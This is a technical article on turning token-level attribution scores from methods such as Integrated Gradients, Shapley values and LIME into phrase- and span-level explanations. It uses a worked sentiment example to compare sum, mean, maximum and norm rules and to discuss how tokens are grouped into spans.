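# Aggregating token-level attribution scores into span-level explanations

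## Token scores and what a span explanation should say

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number. In text, the parts are tokens, the units that a language model reads. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is often split into several tokens, called subwords. Each token's number is its attribution score, which measures how much the token contributed to a chosen output. The score is positive if the token raised that output and negative if the token lowered it.

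People who ask why a model classified a review as positive usually expect the answer to point to words, phrases or sentences in the review. Each of these is a span, a contiguous run of tokens that the analyst treats as one unit. To score a span from its tokens, the analyst needs an aggregation rule, a function that turns several token scores into one. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) call aggregation "a fundamental but often overlooked step" in *Inseq*, their paper on a software library for explaining generated text. In their example, the word "Explanation" splits into "Expl" and "anation", and each piece receives a separate score for every dimension of its embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. If the embedding has 1,000 dimensions, this one word has 2,000 scores.

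*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that, in an experiment with randomized highlights, the score shown on an adjacent word affected how important people judged a word to be. The effect differed between left and right neighbours, and between neighbours inside and outside the same phrase. An analyst who shows raw token scores therefore leaves readers to combine them without a stated rule.

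### The running example

All the calculations use the sentence "The film is not at all bad, warm and funny in the second half of the story." Suppose that a model classifies film reviews, that we want to explain its score for the class "positive review", and that every word and punctuation mark is one token. The attribution scores below are invented.

| Part of the sentence | Scores, in order |
|---|---|
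| Span A, "not at all bad" | +0.62, +0.04, +0.04, −0.58 |
| Span B, "warm and funny" | +0.20, +0.02, +0.18 |
| Span C, "in the second half of the story" | +0.06 for each of the seven words |
| "The", "film", "is", the comma and the full stop | 0 each |

The 19 scores sum to 0.94. Span A contains the two scores largest in magnitude in the sentence, which have opposite signs, while span C contains many small scores. Common aggregation rules rank different spans as most important.

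### Targets, baselines and completeness

Every attribution score is relative to a target, the output quantity being explained. For a classifier, the target is usually the probability of a class or its logit, the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. For a text generator, it may be the log-probability of one generated word. Sarti and colleagues also support contrastive targets, such as the difference between the probabilities of two candidate words, which help explain why the model wrote one word and not the other. The choice of target can reverse a score's sign. The −0.58 on "bad" is for the target "positive review", and the same token could well have a positive score for "negative review".

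Most scores are relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the tokens. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For text, they recommend an embedding vector of all zeros. They acknowledge that no real text corresponds to this vector, but training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a zero vector can reasonably represent a word with no importance. Another option is to use padding tokens, which normally fill unused positions in the input.

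Changing the baseline can change the attribution scores even when the function and its output stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the Integrated Gradients method gives each variable a score of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first variable and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the baseline.

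Completeness is the property that all the attribution scores add up to the difference between the output on the input $x$ and the output on the baseline $x'$:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of token $i$. If a method with this property had produced the scores in the running example, the model's positive-review score would be 0.94 higher on the sentence than on the baseline. Completeness matters for spans because it lets us read the sum of a span's token scores as a share of a known total. Sundararajan and colleagues used it this way on a chemistry model, where pairs of bonded atoms together accounted for 46% of one prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. However, completeness constrains only the total, so many different divisions among the tokens satisfy it.

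### How five methods score a token

Perturbation-based methods change the input and measure the effect on the target, while gradient-based methods use derivatives of the target with respect to the input. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a library for explaining language models, uses these terms and notes that a gradient is the limit of an infinitesimally small perturbation.

Occlusion is the simplest perturbation method. It replaces one token with a reference value, runs the model again and uses the drop in the target as the token's score. The running example would need 19 runs plus one on the intact sentence. Occlusion does not satisfy completeness. In the product $x_1 x_2$, removing either variable takes the output from 1 to 0, so each variable scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, although the output changes by only 1.

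Gradient times input multiplies each component of a token's embedding by the derivative of the target with respect to that component. It takes less computation than most methods because one backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives. It satisfies completeness only if the model is linear, and it is badly inaccurate where the target has levelled off. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, Sarpong and Commey calculate that the output rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but gradient times input at $x = 1$ is 0.034.

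Integrated Gradients repairs this by averaging the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

On the same function it returns the full 0.993. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the scores sum to the integral of $f$'s derivative along the line. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral. They advise users to check that the scores add up to the difference in $f$ between the two ends of the line, and to take more steps if they do not.

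*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction. For text, LIME typically deletes random sets of words from the sentence, records the classifier's output on each shortened version, and fits a linear regression that gives more weight to versions close to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) points to documented instability across repeated runs. Whether LIME satisfies completeness depends on its settings, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that its usual weights and penalty do not guarantee it.

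Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. When tokens are added to the baseline one at a time, each addition changes the target by some amount. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In any single order, the changes add up to the difference between the final output and the baseline output, so the averages do too, and completeness holds. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of tokens, which means $2^{19}$, or 524,288, subsets for the 19 tokens of the running example. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if it has no penalty, covers all subsets and uses one particular weighting. That weighting is infinite for the full sentence and the empty one, so the fitted model must match both outputs exactly, which guarantees completeness. Programs usually fit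 the regression to a sample of subsets.

Two methods that satisfy completeness can divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$ because $x_1$ limits the minimum all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign ½ to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". On real models, the differences between methods are large. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

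Newer methods keep the additive form. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits each internal state of a language model into one component per input token. It carries these components through the layers while holding the attention weights and feedforward activations fixed. The scores add up to the output logit rather than to a difference from a baseline. The main experiments rank subword tokens, though the method can also score words.

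### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have both properties, only one or neither. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never carried out.

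Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlights look sensible only when the answer is correct, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement of the explanations. They think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and call for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

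Most readers of the example would accept "warm and funny" as a reason for a positive verdict more readily than "in the second half of the story", but the model may have relied on either. Grouping tokens into phrases makes an explanation easier to read and therefore more plausible, but showing that it is also more faithful requires separate evidence.

The limited evidence available is mixed. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared scores for single tokens, token pairs and span pairs on two small, older models, BERT-base and BART-base. Span pairs agreed better with human annotations than single tokens did. Span pairs also did better when the model saw only the highlighted text, but single tokens did better when that text was removed.

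Later work raises doubts about the token scores. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested four methods on five language models, using questions where they knew which supplied passage, if any, the answer came from. Integrated Gradients and attention weights were inaccurate in most settings, and all four methods lost accuracy as the passages grew longer. A span score calculated from misleading token scores is likely to be misleading too, even if the aggregation rule is sensible.

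### Credit, deletion and contribution alone

The question "How important is this phrase?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may differ. Let $u(S)$ be the target when the tokens in the set $S$ are present and baseline values replace all the others. Let $D$ be the full set of tokens and $T$ the tokens of the span.

- **Credit** is the part of the total change, $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, that a method assigns to the span. Methods that satisfy completeness divide exactly this total.
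- **The deletion effect** is $u(D) - u(D \setminus T)$, the fall in the target when the span disappears and the rest of the text stays.
- **The contribution alone** is $u(T) - u(\varnothing)$, the rise in the target when the span appears and everything else stays at the baseline.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many attribution methods in one mathematical framework, gives the last two formulas for single features and notes that occlusion also works on groups of features. Deletion measures a feature's effect only in the context of the full input, and the contribution alone measures it only in the context of the empty input. A Shapley value averages the effect over all the contexts in between.

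If the model added up a separate effect for each token, the three quantities would be equal. They differ when tokens interact, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Two small functions illustrate this, both with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The product $x_1 x_2$ equals 1 only when both variables keep their input values, while $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals 1 when at least one does.

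| Score of $x_1$ | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Credit (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |
| Deletion effect | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution alone | 0 | 1 |

The variable gets the same credit in both columns, although it is indispensable in one and redundant in the other. Removing a phrase with moderate credit may therefore overturn the prediction, or it may change nothing because another phrase is enough to produce the same prediction.

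In the running example, the credit of "not at all bad" is some part of the 0.94. Its deletion effect is the difference between the model's output on the whole sentence and its output with those four tokens set to baseline values. Its contribution alone depends on the output with the other 15 tokens set to the baseline instead. The invented token scores determine neither quantity. Computing both for spans A, B and C would take eight model outputs: one for the full sentence, one for the baseline and two for each span. Some of those inputs would look strange, such as "The film is, warm and funny", so part of the change in output may come from the odd wording rather than the loss of the phrase.

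The right quantity to report depends on how the explanation will be used. An editor who wants to know whether cutting a phrase would change the verdict needs the deletion effect. Someone looking for trigger words needs the contribution each word makes by itself. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model that sorts questions by type, the name "charles" stood out as a trigger for the yes/no class. That score assigns credit to the name. Running the model on "charles" with every other word at the baseline would directly test whether the name is enough to produce the classification.

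## Preparing the scores: one number per token, and tokens grouped into spans

An aggregation rule needs one score for each token and a list of spans. Gradient-based methods supply neither, because they score every embedding dimension separately and do not mark words or phrases. The analyst must therefore choose how to combine each token's dimension scores into one number and how to group tokens into spans. Either choice can change which span ranks highest.

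### From embedding dimensions to one score

Let $u_{jk}$ be the value that a method gives to dimension $k$ of token $j$, and let $d$ be the number of dimensions. Three common ways to reduce these values to one score are

$$\text{sum: } \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{jk}, \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{jk}, \qquad L_2 \text{ norm: } \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{jk}^2}.$$

A fourth option, the $L_1$ norm, adds the absolute values. Suppose embeddings had only three dimensions and three of the scores in "not at all bad" came from the following invented values.

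| Token | Values | Sum | Mean | $L_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | +0.70, −0.20, +0.12 | +0.62 | +0.21 | 0.74 |
| "at" | +0.50, −0.40, −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.01 | 0.64 |
| "bad" | −0.66, +0.20, −0.12 | −0.58 | −0.19 | 0.70 |

Squaring the values discards their signs. If all three values for "bad" changed sign, its sum would become +0.58, but its norm would still be 0.70. The norm also doesn't reflect cancellation between dimensions. The values for "at" nearly cancel, yet its norm is almost as large as that of "bad".

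Only the sum keeps completeness. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness over all the embedding values, so $\sum_j \sum_k u_{jk} = f(x) - f(x')$, and summing over dimensions just groups these terms by token. The mean divides the total by $d$, so in a model with 768 dimensions the running example's 0.94 would shrink to about 0.0012. Because $d$ is the same for every token, the mean preserves signs and rankings, and multiplying by $d$ restores the total. The norm has no such correction. The three norms in the table add up to 2.08, while the three sums add up to 0.08.

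For gradient times input, summing over dimensions gives the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. This is still current practice. *ABLE* (2026), which represents language models by their attribution scores, uses this dot product to give each token of a multiple-choice question a signed score for every answer option.

The sum is harder to justify for raw gradients. Adding the derivatives gives the rate at which the target changes when every dimension rises by the same small amount, but no change of wording shifts the dimensions that way. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the norm the easiest option for raw gradients, but notes that it gives no polarity. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) used the squared $L_2$ norm for gradients and a sum for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output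 score back through the network one layer at a time.

Names in this literature are not always reliable. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists earlier papers that reduced the same kind of gradient with the $L_1$ norm, the $L_2$ norm or the mean. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) uses "L2 norm" for a sum of squares without the square root. Omitting the root keeps the ranking of tokens but changes the ratios between their scores, which matters when an analyst adds token scores together. "Bad" and "at" would score 0.49 and 0.41 instead of 0.70 and 0.64.

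### Evidence on norms and signed scores

The most direct comparison comes from Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples, with three random seeds each. They explained the models' predictions for English sentence pairs and for translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar scores to corresponding words in two translations, so they matched the words with a word-alignment program and measured the rank correlation between the scores.

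In a second test, they trained BERT models on English data and measured how well the scores ranked words highlighted by human annotators above other words. They used mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Method | Translations, mean | Translations, $L_2$ | Highlights, mean | Highlights, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.059 | 0.720 | 0.395 | 0.651 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.188 | 0.610 | 0.473 | 0.633 |
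| Absolute gradient | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.653 | 0.653 |

The norm performs much better in every row except the last, where the values are already absolute before the reduction. Zaman and Belinkov did not test the sum, but their results for the mean also apply to it, because multiplying every score by the same $d$ changes neither a rank correlation nor a ranking of words.

Zaman and Belinkov got a much weaker result from a third test, in which they deleted the highest-scoring words. For gradient times input, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.295 with the mean and 0.315 with the norm. For Integrated Gradients, it fell by 0.304 and 0.310. They argue that deletion produces unnatural sentences, and that the resulting noise hides real differences between methods.

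The norm's large lead on the first two tests may have another explanation. Human highlights have no sign, so an annotator might well mark "bad" in the running example as important, but ranking by signed score puts it last of the 19 tokens, while ranking by norm puts it near the top. In the translation test, disagreement between translations counts against a method, but agreement does not prove that its scores are faithful, because a norm could agree across languages merely by being large for the same kinds of word. The comparison did not include the absolute value of the mean, which would have shown how much of the norm's advantage came from dropping the sign.

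Later results do not support a general preference for norms. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explained a model's preference for a singular or plural verb, using a dataset of about 29,000 sentences. The known answer was the verb's subject, so they checked whether it was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Score | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
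|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the raw gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input, signed | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The norm did much better on the two older models but worse on Llama. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reduction, because the two methods start from different vectors. It does show that a signed score can work well, since AttnLRP, a signed version of relevance propagation for transformers, found the subject in 88.4% of cases on Llama-3.2-1B.

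Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, provide further evidence that the dot product is not what makes gradient times input weak. They measured how much of the correct answer's probability remained when the model saw only the top tokens, and subtracted how much remained without them. On factual prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, gradient times input scored 8.69 and random scores 8.56. Their own method scored 28.09. It also takes a dot product with the token's embedding, but it replaces the gradient with a vector traced back from the target through a simplified version of the network.

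For span scores, the sum is the better default with Integrated Gradients and other methods that satisfy completeness, because it keeps both the sign and the total. An analyst who needs only the size of an effect can take the absolute value later, but the sign cannot be recovered from a norm. Norms are still reasonable for raw gradients if the report calls them measures of sensitivity. Arras and colleagues note that $L_1$ norms and squared $L_2$ norms can be added across tokens. However, the total measures the size of the whole gradient, not a change in the output.

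Software can break completeness after the scores are summed. Inseq, a library for explaining generated text, rescales scores by default when it reduces them, so the analyst must turn rescaling off to keep the original total. It is also best to check completeness before grouping tokens. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026), a comparison of attribution methods for models that read documents, runs this check on the raw values because its word scores are also divided by the number of tokens in the word.

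### Why span boundaries come first

A sentence with $n$ tokens contains $n(n+1)/2$ contiguous spans, so the running example has 190. An analyst who looks at the scores before choosing a span can find one to support almost any story. For example, adding up the same token scores gives +0.70 for "not at all", +0.12 for "not at all bad" and −0.54 for "all bad".

The safeguard is to choose a segmentation method and its settings in advance and apply them to every text. Saifullah and colleagues do this with a mask that assigns each token to a word before they compute any scores. Some methods instead use the scores to find spans, but they need separate checks that those spans did not arise by chance.

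### Merging subwords into words

Most tokenizers mark word boundaries, either on the token that begins a word or on the tokens that continue one. Inseq uses these marks to merge subwords automatically. If the tokenizer marks word beginnings, Inseq joins every unmarked token to the word before it.

This procedure has two pitfalls. First, a comma usually has no word-beginning mark, so it joins the preceding word, and "bad" in the running example would become "bad,". This is harmless here because the comma's score is 0, but punctuation does not always score 0. Second, Inseq looks for one particular mark by default. If the tokenizer uses a different one, Inseq issues a warning and merges nothing, and anyone who misses the warning will mistake subword scores for word scores.

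Merging the pieces of a word matters because scores can be spread unevenly across them. Hong and colleagues give two examples from DePass, which normally tracks one component per token.

| Word | Scores of its subwords | Sum | Score as a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catalonia" | 6.16, 1.27 | 7.43 | 6.38 |
| "Danielle" | −0.01, 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| "Darrieux" | 2.00, 2.69, 1.36 | 6.05 | 4.12 |

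The last column comes from treating the word as one component from the start of the calculation. It differs from the sum because DePass divides the output of each feedforward neuron among the components with a softmax, a function that gives every component a positive share. If eight tokens were equally relevant to a neuron, the two pieces of "Catalonia" would together receive 2/8 of its output, whereas the whole word, as one of seven equally relevant components, would receive only 1/7. The other steps are linear, so they would give the same result either way.

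The scores for the "Catalonia" prompt add up to nearly the same total either way, 26.19 with subwords and 26.16 with whole words, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding. Merging first therefore transfers credit between words, and an analyst should say whether they merged the subwords before or after calculating the scores. Hong and colleagues also suggest that a high score on one subword may show which part of a name triggers the model's memory of the whole, so the subword scores are worth keeping even when the explanation displays words.

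### Readers already merge some words

Word scores may still be too fine-grained for readers. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* recruited 100 people through a crowdsourcing site and showed them 150 sentences from Wikipedia. Colours marked each word's importance to a model that supposedly judged whether the sentence was factual. Participants rated how important one random word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random for 64 participants and came from Shapley-based scores for the other 36.

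A statistical model then predicted the ratings from the word's own score, its length and other properties, and the difference between its score and those of its neighbours. The study counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if they formed a small grammatical unit and also occurred together unusually often. With random colours, the tests for a neighbour's influence gave these results:

| Neighbour | Outside the phrase | Inside the phrase |
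|---|---|---|
| Left | p = 0.002 | p = 0.038 |
| Right | p = 0.049 | p = 0.578 |

A strongly coloured left neighbour made a rated word with a moderate score seem more important when both were in the same phrase. If the neighbour was outside the phrase, it made the word seem less important. With Shapley-based colours, the influence inside a phrase came from the right neighbour instead, and its direction varied with the word's own score.

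These effects are modest. The word's own colour was by far the strongest predictor, and two of the three significant p-values are close to the 0.05 threshold. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who saw only one kind of display. The results support treating phrases as a natural unit for readers, but the study did not test whether giving a phrase a single colour removes the bias.

### Dividing a sentence into phrases

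Shallow parsing is the simplest way to find phrases. It marks short, non-overlapping phrases without working out how they fit together. It would typically divide the end of the running example into "in", "the second half", "of" and "the story". Each token belongs to one unit, which makes later arithmetic easy, but the units are small and prepositions often stand alone.

A constituency tree nests smaller phrases inside larger ones. For example, "the story" is inside "of the story", which is inside "the second half of the story", which is inside "in the second half of the story". A phrase at any level can serve as a span, so the analyst must choose the level beforehand. One option is to use the smallest constituents with more than one word, which is the grammatical part of the definition in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*.

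A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use such a tree in MExGen, a framework that scores spans directly by changing them. Their segmentation has two passes:

1. Start at the root of the tree and measure each branch below it. A branch within the maximum length becomes a phrase. The algorithm divides a longer branch in the same way, and the word at the top of each divided branch becomes a phrase of its own.
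2. Rejoin fragments. The algorithm restores noun phrases that the first pass broke up, then attaches certain single words to a neighbour. A preposition can join the phrase that depends on it, for example, and "and" can join one of the items it connects. No phrase formed by attaching a single word may exceed the maximum length.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues set the maximum at ten words in their experiments and did not count punctuation. If a branch is made up of separate pieces of text, they treat each piece as its own branch, so every phrase is contiguous.

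The length limit can change the explanation considerably. Suppose a parser makes "is" the root of the running example, attaches "film", "not", "bad" and "in" to it, and attaches "at all" and "warm and funny" to "bad". With a limit of ten words, the first pass produces "at all bad, warm and funny", with a total score of −0.10, and "in the second half of the story", with a total of +0.42. With a limit of five, "warm and funny" can stand alone at +0.40, while the last seven words split into "in the second half" at +0.24 and "of the story" at +0.18. Setting "not" aside, the most positive phrase changes from "in the second half of the story" to "warm and funny", although every token score stays the same.

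This parse also separates "not" from "bad" under both limits. Grammatical units do not always match units of meaning, and negation is an important example in sentiment analysis. An analyst who wants to keep "not at all bad" together can add a rule that joins a negation to the word it negates. The rule must apply to every text, even where it makes the explanation less appealing.

Sentences suit longer inputs, where there would be too many phrase scores to read easily. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses a standard sentence splitter to divide a model's response into separate targets. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) assigns each token to the sentence that contains it before averaging the scores. Sentence boundaries are easier to find than phrase boundaries, although abbreviations, lists and computer code can cause a splitter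 to divide text in the wrong place. Sentence scores also give less detail than phrase scores. The running example is a single sentence, so its sentence score would be 0.94 and would not show the effect of the negation or the praise.

### Tokens that fit no span

Punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") often look like clutter in an explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues exclude units without letters or digits and let users ignore stop words. Ignoring stop words is risky because many standard English lists include "not". In the running example, such a list would remove the largest positive score and could leave "bad", at −0.58, as the only visible part of "not at all bad".

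Special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, can also receive scores. The start token scored 0.28 and 0.30 in the two prompts that Hong and colleagues used for their subword examples. Arras and colleagues found that one attribution method gave high scores to both the start token of Llama-3.2-1B and the verb's subject. Jantsch and colleagues excluded special tokens when they tested factual prompts by removing tokens. For reviews and reading passages, they removed tokens only from the review or passage itself.

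Leaving such tokens out of the display is reasonable, but deleting their scores breaks completeness. A separate entry for "other tokens" preserves it, because the spans and this entry still add up to the original total. The entry also lets the reader see when much of the score lies outside the displayed text.

A span boundary can fall inside a token when annotators mark characters rather than tokens, or when an analyst compares models whose tokenizers divide the same text differently. The usual remedy is to extend the span to the end of the token. The attribution method provides no evidence for dividing the token's score evenly among its characters, although doing so would look more precise. If two spans meet inside one token, a fixed rule should assign the token to one of them so that its score is not counted twice. Inseq rejects overlapping spans when it aggregates scores.

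Merging tokens across the boundary between a prompt and the generated text needs similar care. The documentation in Inseq's code describes a prompt that ends in "world" and a continuation that begins with a comma. Automatic merging joins them into "world,", but the method explained only the generated part, so the score shown for the whole unit belongs to the comma alone.

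## Combining token scores by sum, mean, maximum or norm

Once the analyst has reduced each token to one score and fixed the spans, an aggregation rule turns the scores in each span into a single number. Six rules cover most current practice. For a span of $n$ tokens with scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, they are

$$\text{sum: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_i a_i,$$

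$$\text{absmax: } a_k \text{ with } k = \arg\max_i |a_i|, \qquad \text{sum of absolute values: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i|, \qquad L_2 \text{ norm: } \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2}.$$

The sum measures how much of the total change in the output is attributed to the span. It keeps the sign, and it is the only one of the six that preserves completeness. The mean measures the contribution per token and also keeps the sign. If a report gives both the mean and the span's length $n$, readers can multiply them to recover the sum.

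The maximum shows whether any token in the span strongly supports the target, but it discards a negative score whenever another token scores higher. In the running example, "all" and "bad" score +0.04 and −0.58, so the maximum is +0.04. Absmax takes the score with the largest absolute value and keeps its sign, which gives −0.58. Both rules use only one token's score, so neither preserves completeness.

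The sum of absolute values and the $L_2$ norm measure the strength of the scores but lose both sign and completeness. They are $p$-norms, $\left(\sum_i |a_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$, with $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ respectively. As $p$ grows, the norm approaches the largest absolute score, which is the absolute value of absmax. Raising $p$ therefore shifts the emphasis from many small scores to a few large ones.

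### Three different winners

Applied to the running example, the rules give these scores:

| Rule | A: "not at all bad" | B: "warm and funny" | C: "in the second half of the story" | Highest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.42 | C | 0.94 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.06 | B | 0.22 |
| Maximum | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.06 | A | 0.88 |
| Absmax | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.06 | A | 0.88 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.28 | 0.40 | 0.42 | A | 2.10 |
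| $L_2$ norm | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.16 | A | 1.28 |

Every word outside the three spans scores 0, so the span sums add up to the full change of 0.94 in the model's output, which no other method reproduces. Sums of absolute values can also be added across spans, but their total of 2.10 measures the combined size of the positive and negative token scores.

The sum ranks "in the second half of the story" first, although no word in it scores above 0.06. If the span began one word later, at "the", its sum would fall to 0.36 and "warm and funny" would rank first instead. The mean ranks "warm and funny" first by a wide margin. The other four rules rank "not at all bad" first. That span comes last under both the sum and the mean because its two strong scores have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

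### Length bias and dilution

Two extreme cases show how each rule's result depends on span length. In the first, all $n$ tokens in the span have the same positive score $s$. In the second, one token scores $s$ and the rest score 0.

| Rule | Every token scores $s$ | One token scores $s$, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $ns$ | $s$ |
| Mean | $s$ | $s/n$ |
| Maximum and absmax | $s$ | $s$ |
| Sum of absolute values | $ns$ | $s$ |
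| $L_2$ norm | $\sqrt{n}\,s$ | $s$ |

The sum favours long spans when most scores are small and positive. This is correct for measuring how much credit a passage receives, because seven words that each add 0.06 together account for 0.42. But it misleads readers who take the top-ranked span to be the most striking phrase.

The mean removes this advantage but averages a decisive word with weaker ones. "Not" scores 0.62 by itself, but "not at all" has a mean of 0.23. Adding tokens can also raise the sum while lowering the mean. Joining spans B and C into "warm and funny in the second half of the story" gives a sum of 0.82, about twice that of B alone, but the mean falls from 0.13 to 0.08.

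*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) provides evidence that dividing scores by length can make results much worse. It studies the related problem of finding the training documents that contributed to a model's behaviour. The methods produce a term for each token, so the researcher must combine these terms into one score per document. Some tests included irrelevant decoy documents of 12 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the relevant ones. The table gives the share of relevant documents that each method retrieved. Grad-Dot compares gradients with a dot product, while EK-FAC also corrects for the curvature of the training loss.

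| Token terms and rule | Grad-Dot | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, mean | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Log-odds, mean | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Log-odds, sum | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Replacing the mean with a sum of the same log-odds terms changed the result from near-total failure to success. The effect should usually be smaller for phrases within a sentence, because their lengths rarely differ by a factor of ten. It could be just as large if an analyst compares single words with whole paragraphs.

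The best rule in most of these tests was the mean of the $k$ highest token scores, a compromise between the mean and the maximum. If every unit has more than $k$ tokens, the rule always divides by $k$. With $k = 2$, the running example gives 0.33 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.06 for C. This rule does not dilute two strong words in a long span, but it ignores strong negative scores, as the maximum does.

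Rules that select the highest scores also have a subtler length bias, because a longer span has more chances to contain a high score by chance. If token scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, the expected maximum would be 0.85 standard deviations for three tokens and 1.35 for seven. The table above does not show this bias because its scores contain no noise.

One extra number can show whether a large sum comes from a few words or many. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which studies feature attributions for models of gene data, uses the participation ratio:

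$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |a_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

It estimates the effective number of features that contribute to an explanation. For the spans in the running example, it gives 2.3 for A, 2.2 for B and 7.0 for C. "Warm and funny" and "in the second half of the story" have nearly equal sums, but two words provide almost all of the first sum, while the second is spread evenly over seven.

### Sensitivity to how the tokenizer splits words

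If a different tokenizer split "funny" into two subwords and the attribution method divided its score of 0.18 equally between them, the sum for "warm and funny" would still be 0.40, but the mean would fall from 0.13 to 0.10. If "warm" were split this way instead, absmax would fall from 0.20 to 0.18. Only the sum always stays the same when a token's score is divided among its subwords.

The mean also depends on whether the analyst combines the tokens in one step or several. The four tokens of "not at all bad" have a mean of +0.03. If the analyst first averages "not at all" to +0.23 and then averages that score with the −0.58 of "bad", the result is −0.17. Weighting each part by its number of tokens avoids the problem. Sums, maxima and norms give the same result either way.

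These properties make the sum the natural choice for merging subwords when a method satisfies completeness. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which explains classifiers that detect biased news, adds up the Shapley values of each word's subwords to preserve their additivity. The R function *collapse_shap* likewise adds the Shapley values of related features, such as the columns that encode one categorical variable, and mllm_shap, a library for multimodal models, adds values within groups of tokens.

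### DocXEval's scaled sum

Saifullah and colleagues chose a different rule for DocXEval because they needed to compare words with patches of an image. Saifullah and colleagues first add up the scores in a group and then multiply the result by the size of the smallest group in the input, divided by the size of the group itself. If $m$ is the number of tokens in the smallest group, the score of a text span is

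$$\frac{m}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = m \times \text{mean}.$$

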